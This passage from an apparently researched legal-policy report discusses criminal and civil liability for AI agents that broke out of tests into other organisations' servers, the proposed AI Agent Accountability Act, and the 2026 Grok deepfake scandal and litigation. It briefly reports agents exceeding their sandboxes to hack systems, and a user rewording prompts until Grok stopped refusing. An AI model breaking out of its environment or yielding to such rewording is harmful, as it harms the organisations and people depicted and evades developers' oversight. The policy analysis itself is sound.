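*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy that requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the accused knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson that he would not use the current CFAA for such hacks. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise identifies the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in as its weak point, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

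Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several of them a repeat would be at least "knowing". His argument would help to prove recklessness but is weaker as proof of intention, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that particular agents are inside a particular company's server at the time. The same distinction protects a developer whose customers commit crimes. An engineer who watched the agents get in and let them continue could not rely on it.

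Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite to the Senate subcommittee. He said the published accounts would read "like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Under the 1909 railway ruling, a company could be guilty if an employee hacked a rival to get it better test results, but a model is not an employee.

Federal enforcement policy focuses on people who deliberately misuse AI. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including through AI agents. Regulators and civil courts can act against a wider range of conduct. The European Commission, which is investigating the same incidents, can fine a company for negligence. In September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and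 Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 was about how to close this gap. Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, he had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

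Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that they planned to. No bill number seems to have been widely reported, and the proposal does not appear to have become law by early December.

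The most detailed account is a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which describes amendments to the CFAA that would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and "knew or should have known" that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

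These accounts describe different levels of fault for the developer. "Reckless design" implies recklessness, whereas "should have known" implies negligence, which is easier to prove. The difference would matter less for the largest developers, because they measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. A trial would then mainly concern whether the safeguards were reasonable.

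As 葉 describes it, a developer can be liable even if the agent did not act alone. If a criminal told an agent to attack a hospital and it complied because the developer had left out an obvious safeguard, the criminal and the developer could both be guilty under the same statute. This differs sharply from accomplice law, under which a developer that did not want the crime is usually not liable.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a voluntary safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding".

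Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a role, but that the hacking statutes could be limited by the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He pointed first to existing civil law, namely negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. He also proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already allows civil claims, but only over a violation, so the victim of a runaway agent would have to prove intent, just as a prosecutor would.

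Ohm recommended strict liability for the worst outcomes, by which, Liu reports, he meant physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. He seems to have had in mind mainly liability to pay compensation. American courts have long made companies that use explosives pay for the damage even when they were careful, on the view that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should bear its costs. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has also taken a civil approach. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

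### Arguments for punishing companies and executives

Senators who back criminal liability argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The largest developers can treat damages and moderate fines as a cost of doing business, and shareholders bear most of them, but executives have to serve prison sentences themselves. Murphy has said that executives whose products cause harm might face jail.

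American law already punishes some executives who did not intend a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. Food law has used this rule for decades without driving executives out of the supermarket industry, probably in part because the penalties are light.

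Criminal investigators can also act when victims do not know they are victims. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered would not have known they had grounds to sue until Anthropic told them. This is a good argument for public enforcement, but a regulator with inspection powers could do the same without criminal charges.

### Arguments against

People should be able to know in advance what a criminal law prohibits, and a requirement to use "reasonable safeguards" for a new kind of agent is vague. Laboratories disagree about how to contain their models, and a method that looks sound may fail within a month. Prosecutors have struggled with design cases even for familiar products. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. A jury would find it harder to judge the design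 of a sandbox meant to contain a model. Congress could reduce the vagueness by defining the offence as a breach of a published technical standard, but someone would first have to write one for agents.

The objection to punishment without fault is strongest when the harm could have surprised a careful company. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) reports that the lawyer Avinash Singh describes the Australian government's planned AI reforms as including a "failure to prevent" offence, and questions whether criminal law suits systems whose behaviour may be unpredictable. Britain's similar offence for fraud excuses a large company that had reasonable procedures, so in effect it punishes bad management. Without such a defence, a laboratory could be convicted even if it had taken every known precaution.

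Punishment may also fall on the wrong person. Under American water law, spilling oil into a river through ordinary negligence is a crime. In the 1990s, Edward Hanousek, a railway supervisor in Alaska, was sentenced to six months in prison after a digger operator on his project hit an oil pipeline while Hanousek was at home. In an AI lab, the equivalent defendant might be the engineer who misconfigured a test, rather than the executives who set the deadline and didn't know about the mistake.

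The most practical worry is that the threat of charges would lead companies to disclose less. Anthropic found its three break-ins by choosing to read through old test records, and its findings are now evidence. If such findings could support a charge, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to look for them. Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing that many incidents may already go unreported. However, the threat of charges could also lead companies to keep more records, though they might not publish them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to relax a safeguard, because a written analysis of the risk can be a defence against a charge of recklessness.

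Lawmakers could protect disclosure directly. The Justice Department's Criminal Division already offers not to prosecute companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the harm, unless there are aggravating circumstances. American aviation is more lenient: a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, through a confidential system run by NASA, can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect an AI laboratory that searched its records and reported what it found, but not one that watched an agent attack a hospital and let it continue.

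## The Grok image scandal of 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network X. Both companies now belong to his rocket company SpaceX, which has renamed xAI "SpaceX Super Intelligence". Unlike the cases in which the laboratories' AI agents broke out of their tests, the Grok case involved customers, who requested the pictures. Grok made them, and X published many of them.

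### Three million images in eleven days

An X user could tag the @grok account in a reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to edit it. In December 2025 many users found that Grok would undress a stranger or put her in a bikini. Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

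The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

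The estimates imply that the sample contained about 13,000 sexualised images, but only about a hundred that appeared to show children. With so few, chance alone could make the estimate for children about 20% too high or too low, and judging age from a picture adds an error that is harder to measure. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "illegal", and the estimates do not measure how many people asked for the images or how many appeared in them.

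X and xAI sent the American clearing house 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December and 220,234 in January. The increase fits the estimate, though the companies may also have searched harder once they were under scrutiny.

### What the company said and changed

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He also said that month that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok.

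On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the @grok account on its platform from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The state of Oregon, which sued the company in November, says investigators and journalists could still get sexualised images from Grok in some circumstances after the change.

xAI's terms of service put the responsibility on users in two ways. They forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", and they contain an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims over what he generates. The company has also used its terms against people who say they are victims. After Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued it in New York, xAI sued her in Texas for breaking the terms by suing in the wrong place, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports. In another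 case, lawyers for the plaintiffs objected that the company had revised the terms in the middle of the lawsuit, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

### The lawsuit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old Grok user from South Carolina, apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own model produced. Harwood had been facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors since earlier in the year. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* notes that the 12-page complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January post.

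xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false identities and uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children. Grok refused his requests, the company says, and he kept rewording them until it complied. xAI wants damages, a permanent ban and, under the indemnity, payment of its costs from any claims by his victims. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that this account moves responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard.

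xAI's own allegations partly weaken its position, because they describe a filter that an amateur could defeat by rephrasing. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* dates the alleged misuse from 8 December to 18 February, so it continued for five weeks after the announcement of new limits on X. By seeking indemnity, xAI also concedes that somebody may be able to make it pay, since it would otherwise need no reimbursement. Techdirt found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so the practical purpose of the indemnity claim is unclear.

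### Proceedings against the company

| Who acted | Date in 2026 | Route | Stage by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Still gathering evidence |
| Women shown in deepfakes | 23 January | Class action in California | Judge refused to pause or move it |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | No decision |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | 3 February | Data protection law | No announced decision |
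| Paris prosecutors | Office search on 3 February | Criminal law | With investigating judges since May |
| Child victims | March | Class action in California | No widely reported ruling on the merits |
| Baltimore | 24 March | City consumer protection law | No widely reported ruling on the merits |
| Oregon and Virginia | 23 November | State consumer protection law | Newly filed |

None of these proceedings seems to have produced a fine, a damages award or a conviction. In September, a federal judge declined to pause the women's January class action or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

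Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X in October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found a fault that sometimes let accounts without age verification see pornography on X. The fault had little to do with Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content and made no findings on them. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke those duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding on a fine.

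The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest networks to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the European Commission agrees with her that Grok was part of X's service or closely connected to it, the omission is X's own failure and occurred before any user typed a request. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

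The French case could have the most serious consequences for individuals. It began in 2025 as an inquiry into X's algorithms, and Musk dismissed that inquiry as politically motivated. Prosecutors later widened it to suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and to Grok's sexual deepfakes. Musk was summoned for 20 April but did not appear. On 7 May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). The judges had apparently not done this by late August, when Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for it in a forthcoming book (Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026)).

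French law defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps with a crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove that Musk wanted anyone to abuse children. xAI is more directly connected to the crime than Telegram was in the case against its founder, Pavel Durov, because xAI's model made the pictures while Telegram carried other people's material. Prosecutors would still have to show what particular people at xAI knew, and when.

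Oregon and Virginia avoid most of these questions by accusing the company of deceiving customers when it advertised "zero tolerance" of child exploitation without the safeguards to match. The states have to prove that the promises were misleading, which doesn't depend on what any user intended. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's graver allegation that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a lagging product. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each account, a million accounts would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion, but the parties will dispute how to count violations.

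### What happened to users

xAI says that in 2026, up to mid-July, it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the clearing house, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The figures come from the company's own complaint against Harwood, and they don't show how many of the suspects had used Grok to make images. American law requires online services to report child abuse material they find, so the reports are not simply evidence of goodwill.

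Oregon says that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has submitted since 2025 initially contained what investigators needed. In a lawsuit, a girl in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at the age of 11. xAI reported him in February but, she alleges, sent only the original photograph and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and his internet address. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* reports that a man found to have made 7,000 such images of his stepdaughter killed himself. His death rules out a prosecution. If the girl's allegations are right, a fuller report from xAI would have led the police to him sooner.

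Maruf reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that Harwood was one of four men arrested in South Carolina. No conviction of a Grok user seems to have been widely reported by early December, although court reports on abuse images may not name the program used to make them. In England, the new offence of creating a deepfake came too late to cover pictures of adults that users made in January and kept private.

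### Did responsibility shift?

No legislature or court has shielded xAI from liability because its users broke the law. The laws that followed mostly extend liability to suppliers, as Britain's section 99 and the EU's ban on undressing tools do, although neither applies to what happened in January.

xAI is trying to shift liability through its terms, but a contract doesn't bind a woman who never used Grok and never agreed to it. For victims with accounts, the terms may determine which court hears the case. xAI told a California court that three judges in the district had already enforced X's clause sending disputes to Texas, but another federal judge there ruled in August that Grok's sign-up screens gave no reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). Even if the indemnity against Harwood is valid, xAI can recover only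 what the 67-year-old defendant can pay.

In practice, police have arrested users while the companies have so far paid no announced penalty, mostly because cases against companies take longer. Police with a file of images can arrest a man in a day, whereas Ofcom has to collect documents from a company and then hear its reply. If responsibility were shifting from the company to users, authorities would be losing interest in the company, but two more states sued it in November. Ofcom's decision to drop part of its case is weak evidence of a shift, because X had fixed the fault and the case still covered the duties closest to the scandal. The Commission closing its case without action would be stronger evidence, though the cause might be the American pressure on European regulators that Vergnolle describes rather than the arrests of users.

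Politicians wanted more than the punishment of users. More than thirty American attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI, demanding that it act against users who had made illegal content, delete the images, and let people on X stop Grok from editing their pictures (D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Minnesota passed a law against undressing apps, and xAI sued to block it. A judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). The company calls for users to be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law" while resisting at least one law aimed at suppliers. However, Techdirt thought that Minnesota's law had real defects, so the lawsuit does not show that xAI opposes every duty on suppliers.

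It is unknown whether the public blames xAI less because users have been arrested. Techdirt's Mike Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online, so one would expect the company's argument to persuade him. He still found xAI's suit wrong, because the company had built and promoted the tool and left that out of its complaint. He is only one commentator, and his view may not reflect the public's.

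### Whether Grok is like a pen

Musk's supporters compared Grok to a pen, which doesn't control what its owner writes. The comparison is partly right, because the user chose the photograph, typed the request and knew that the woman pictured had not agreed. A model that refused every picture of a person in swimwear would also be useless to a clothes shop. xAI has a stronger version of the argument in the Harwood complaint because Grok, unlike a pen, could refuse the request and at first did.

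Unlike the seller of an ordinary tool, xAI kept handling Grok after it reached the customer. Every request ran on xAI's servers, and the company now says its software screens each prompt and checks each image. xAI also set the limits on what users could make. It offered a "spicy" mode that turned pictures into sexualised video clips, and it restricted the editing of real people's pictures within two weeks of Musk's warning to users. On X, the @grok account itself posted the resulting pictures publicly. A closer comparison would be a print shop that makes a picture to a stranger's order and displays it in its own window.

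The print-shop comparison fits the public replies of January best. It fits Harwood's case less well, because xAI says he lied about who he was and kept working around refusals. The dispute in his case is over how good the filter should have been, which is a question of negligence or regulation. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections standard in the industry, such as adequate attack testing before release. The restriction of 14 January suggests that at least one safeguard was quick and easy to add. Victims in American federal courts cannot use that later fix to prove xAI was careless, a rule meant to avoid discouraging repairs, but they can use it to show that the safeguard was feasible if xAI denies it.

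## Whether user crimes relieve developers of responsibility

xAI sued Terry Harwood on the theory that the person who typed the requests should pay for the results. People who worry about new offences for users fear that courts, police and lawmakers will come to agree with xAI. Their argument has four premises:

1. When a user's act is a crime, courts and the public treat the user as the cause of the harm.
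2. Police, prosecutors and regulators have limited resources, so pursuing users leaves less for pursuing developers.
3. Lawmakers accept crimes for users as a substitute for duties on developers.
4. Developers, under less pressure, take less care to prevent misuse.

Holding users criminally liable could shift responsibility away from developers through beliefs about what caused the harm, through enforcement budgets or through politics. Any one of these would be enough to shift it, but victims would be worse off only if developers then took less care.

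### The user as the cause of the harm

A victim who sues in an American court must show a close enough connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A superseding cause, which is a later act by someone else, can break that connection. Crimes are the standard example. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway carelessly let petrol leak from a tank car into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start the fire.

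Most American courts no longer hold that another person's crime always breaks the causal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, so creating new offences for users does not automatically protect developers. A defendant can still be liable when the risk of that very crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and burned himself badly. New York's highest court upheld liability because the school should have locked up the chemicals to prevent such thefts.

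A developer that releases an image model without a filter against sexual deepfakes is in the school's position. It is accused of failing to expect that users would make deepfakes, so the fact that a user made one is hardly a defence. A new offence of making deepfakes may even weaken its case, since legislators usually ban things that people already do. The victim still has to prove that the company owed a duty and was careless, and a court may find an unusual kind of misuse unforeseeable.

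Criminal courts give more weight to the user's own choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. The dead man was an informed adult, and his free decision to inject himself broke the chain of causation. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug, because that offence does not depend on who caused the death. Tool-supply offences and regulatory duties likewise do not depend on who caused the eventual harm.

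How responsible someone is for a harm depends on what they contributed, how much control they had and what they could foresee, and convicting somebody else changes none of these. Outside the courts, people often talk as if each harm carried a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for the user leaves a smaller one for the developer. Philosophers call this mistake the pie fallacy, and Michael Zimmerman drew attention to it in 1985.

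Other people's involvement can still matter indirectly, because it can reduce the developer's own contribution. If a fake image needed both a missing safeguard and a user's request, the developer may be less responsible than if it had made the image unprompted. Its contribution would have been just as small if a software fault had sent the request, although there would have been nobody to convict. One could object, as the House of Lords in effect did in *Kennedy*, that a deliberate human choice counts for more than a software fault. Even if that is right, what matters is the choice, which the user made whether or not the police caught him.

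Compensation is a fixed amount because the payments should add up to the victim's loss. In some American states each defendant pays only its share of the fault, so if a jury assigns 80% to a criminal user who has no money, the developer could pay 20% and the victim could go without the rest. Florida's Supreme Court refused to allow this in 1997, when Wal-Mart wanted to assign part of the fault to a stranger who had shot a customer in its car park. Where courts do allow it, the user's fault reduces what the developer owes, and creating a new criminal offence changes that amount little.

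Psychological experiments support the premise more than the law does. In 2015, Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues published experiments using stories in which two people each did something necessary for an outcome. Participants rated the same action by the first person as less of a cause when the second had broken a rule, for instance by stealing. The effect depended on the outcome needing both actions. By analogy, making deepfakes illegal could make the developer's part look smaller. However, the first person in these stories was innocent, whereas a developer that left out an ordinary safeguard has also broken a norm.

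In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for fatal crashes of cars that a human and a computer drove together. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the computer less than the human. The case where both made mistakes resembles a user and a model failing together, although the driver was careless rather than criminal.

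Gabriel Lima and colleagues found a different pattern in 2023, in three studies with 1,153 participants. The researchers asked separately about blame for an AI system, its designers and its users. When participants thought the harm was worse, they blamed both the designers and the users more, so blaming one group more did not require blaming the other less. The researchers did not tell participants in any of these experiments that a court had punished the user, so the results lack the comparison needed to test the premise.

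### Limited resources

Arresting a user takes resources from an investigation of a developer only if the same organisation would have paid for both. Police and regulators have limited resources, as the low number of British hacking prosecutions shows, but in Britain the police arrest users, while Ofcom investigates companies and can charge large online services fees to cover the cost. Arresting fewer teenagers would therefore not give Ofcom more investigators. In the EU, national police forces are similarly separate from the Commission's AI Office.

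American prosecutors and attorneys general often deal with both users and developers. Suppose an office has 10,000 hours a year, and a case takes 50 hours against a user and 5,000 against a developer. It can bring 200 user cases or two developer cases. If voters count convictions, the office will choose users. If each user case protects five people, 200 cases protect 1,000, so a developer case is better only if it protects more than 500. A case that forced one large company to add a filter could easily do that, but the office might lose it. Xie described a similar problem in China, where police whose superiors set case quotas met them with people who had sold their bank cards.

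The clearest sign of an official preference is in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends that Congress strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams and fraud, and create no new federal body to make rules for AI. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors. This would increase funding for pursuing users without an equivalent increase for supervising developers, though it would not cut existing funding for that supervision.

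Investigating users can also make it easier to build a case against a developer, because police would otherwise have little evidence of how a model had helped users. Florida's investigation of OpenAI began with a shooting suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and Oregon's complaint against xAI draws on the company's reports about users.

### The White House framework

The White House's AI framework, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Among other restrictions, states could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". They could still enforce general laws against developers and users, including laws to prevent fraud and protect children and consumers.

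This wording would reverse the usual effect of a new user offence. Suppose a state wants to fine the maker of an undressing app under an AI-specific law, and the app's customers are breaking no law. The restriction does not apply, because no third party has acted unlawfully. If the state then makes it a crime to create the images, the company can argue that federal law now protects it from the fine. Under ordinary accomplice law, the new crime would instead make it possible for the company to be liable as an accomplice to its customers' offences. If Congress enacted the clause as written, user crimes could therefore remove some of a developer's legal responsibility. The state might still use its general consumer law, and victims might still be able to claim compensation, because "penalize" may not cover it.

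Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects state legislatures to be affected before the courts. A law requiring a companion chatbot to have a plan for users in crisis would probably survive a legal challenge because it clearly regulates the product's design. A law requiring a developer to monitor users and keep adapting its safeguards would be easier to attack as a penalty for what users do. States might avoid laws of the second kind, even though they are the most likely to catch a user who keeps rewording a forbidden request.

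The White House justifies the restrictions by citing the need for one national standard, the interstate nature of AI development, foreign policy and national security. It praises the Take It Down Act but never argues that punishing users makes developer liability unnecessary. It also wants Congress to require companies to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm in AI services that minors are likely to use.

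Congress had not enacted the framework by early December 2026. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026) reported that in June the administration was offering to support online safety legislation in return for overriding state AI laws. The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns platforms' duties to children, and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, but the trade did not involve user crimes. The same month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

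Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate negotiations over a federal duty of care had stalled by late September. The main dispute Stan had described two weeks earlier was over who should run the safety tests. Ted Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. Child safety bills, however, often place duties on companies.

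States were increasingly regulating AI in June, six months after President Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the midterm elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to last but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

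### Section 230

The best-known American liability shield is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under it, an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but not the network. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property or certain sex-trafficking claims, so it would not stop a federal prosecution of an AI company as an accomplice.

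In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read Section 230's liability shield broadly but said that people who post defamatory messages would still be accountable. The victim said America Online's poor records had made it impossible to identify the poster. The ruling is an early example of a court relying on users' liability to make a company's protection more acceptable, although Congress had passed the law to encourage online services and let them moderate content.

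Section 230 probably gives AI developers much less protection than it gives social networks. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and a model composes its own answers. As of April 2026, Tran knew of no case about AI-generated text in which a company had seriously relied on Section 230. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. Tran suggests that companies avoid the question because a court that ruled on Section 230 might also decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, and they would then lose their free-speech defence too.

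### Texas, Congress and Illinois

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, provides that a defendant "may not be found liable if" another person uses the defendant's AI system in a way the act prohibits. This protection applies only in actions for penalties under the act, which only the attorney general can bring, and does not prevent negligence claims under other law.

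The defence also removes little liability, because the Texas act's prohibitions on developers mostly require intent. A developer breaks the law if it intentionally tries to encourage crime, or builds a system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or illegal deepfakes. An undressing app that also offered holiday filters might escape the "sole intent" test, whereas Britain's section 99 can apply even if making intimate images is not a tool's main purpose. The Texas act defines the illegal images by referring to the state's Penal Code, so the tools it bans depend on what is a crime for users. Its text does not give users' guilt as the reason for the defence.

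A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would make developers immune from civil claims over an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on the system in serving a client. Developers would have to publish and update documents about the model's design and limits, and they would lose the immunity if they had been reckless. The immunity would not cover romance scams, because the scammer is not a licensed professional serving a client.

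The RISE Act's findings mention uncertainty about liability but not crime. Its sponsor, the Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, stressed that professionals would keep their legal duty to check the system's output (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). This is a form of the substitution argument, because one party's duty helps to justify another's immunity, but the party with the duty is a professional such as a doctor, not a criminal. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

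Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would limit developers' liability for "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a report, and had followed the protocol, would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not if it had merely been negligent.

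The shield would apply if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, and also if a model acted alone, with no criminal user to punish. Users' guilt therefore cannot be the general reason for the shield, and the bill does not give it as one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described OpenAI's support for the bill as a change from the company's earlier habit of resisting restrictive bills. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law.

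Illinois imposed a duty on AI developers through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. The Daily Herald, a local newspaper, describes the law as similar to the transparency laws in California and New York. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* says that individuals cannot sue under it, which leaves public enforcers largely responsible for addressing the risk of misuse.

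| Measure | Whom it protects, and from what | Status in early December 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Online services, from claims over information others provide | In force since 1996, untested for AI text as of April | Growth of the internet and freedom to moderate |
| Texas AI act | Defendants, from penalties under the act when another person misuses the system | In force | None in the text |
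| RISE Act | Developers, from claims over errors when professionals use AI | Introduced in 2025, no later action reported | Legal certainty and professionals' own duties |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, from liability for disasters | Back in committee in May, not known to have passed | None in the text |
| White House framework | Developers, from state penalties for users' unlawful conduct | Recommendation to Congress | National standard, foreign policy and competitiveness |

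None of these five measures gives the punishment of users as the reason for protecting developers. American gun law shows that a legislature can give that reason. When Congress shielded gun manufacturers in 2005, one of its stated purposes was to stop lawsuits over harm "solely caused by the criminal or unlawful misuse" of guns by others. Murder had long been a crime, however, and Congress acted in response to lawsuits that cities had been bringing against the industry since the late 1990s.

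User crimes could still influence legislators who do not say so. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that public debate has limited room, so moral criticism of individuals crowds out demands for change in companies and governments. They cite research on climate change, where personal consumption has competed with policy for attention. Most of their AI examples concern students who cheat or people who use too much energy, and they accept that individuals are responsible for misuse. Criminal users are a different case because a scandal about them can put the company in the headlines, as Grok's did. The British vote against Baroness Kidron's amendment, partly on the ground that the bill already contained other measures, is better evidence for the premise, though still mixed.

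### The case for shielding developers

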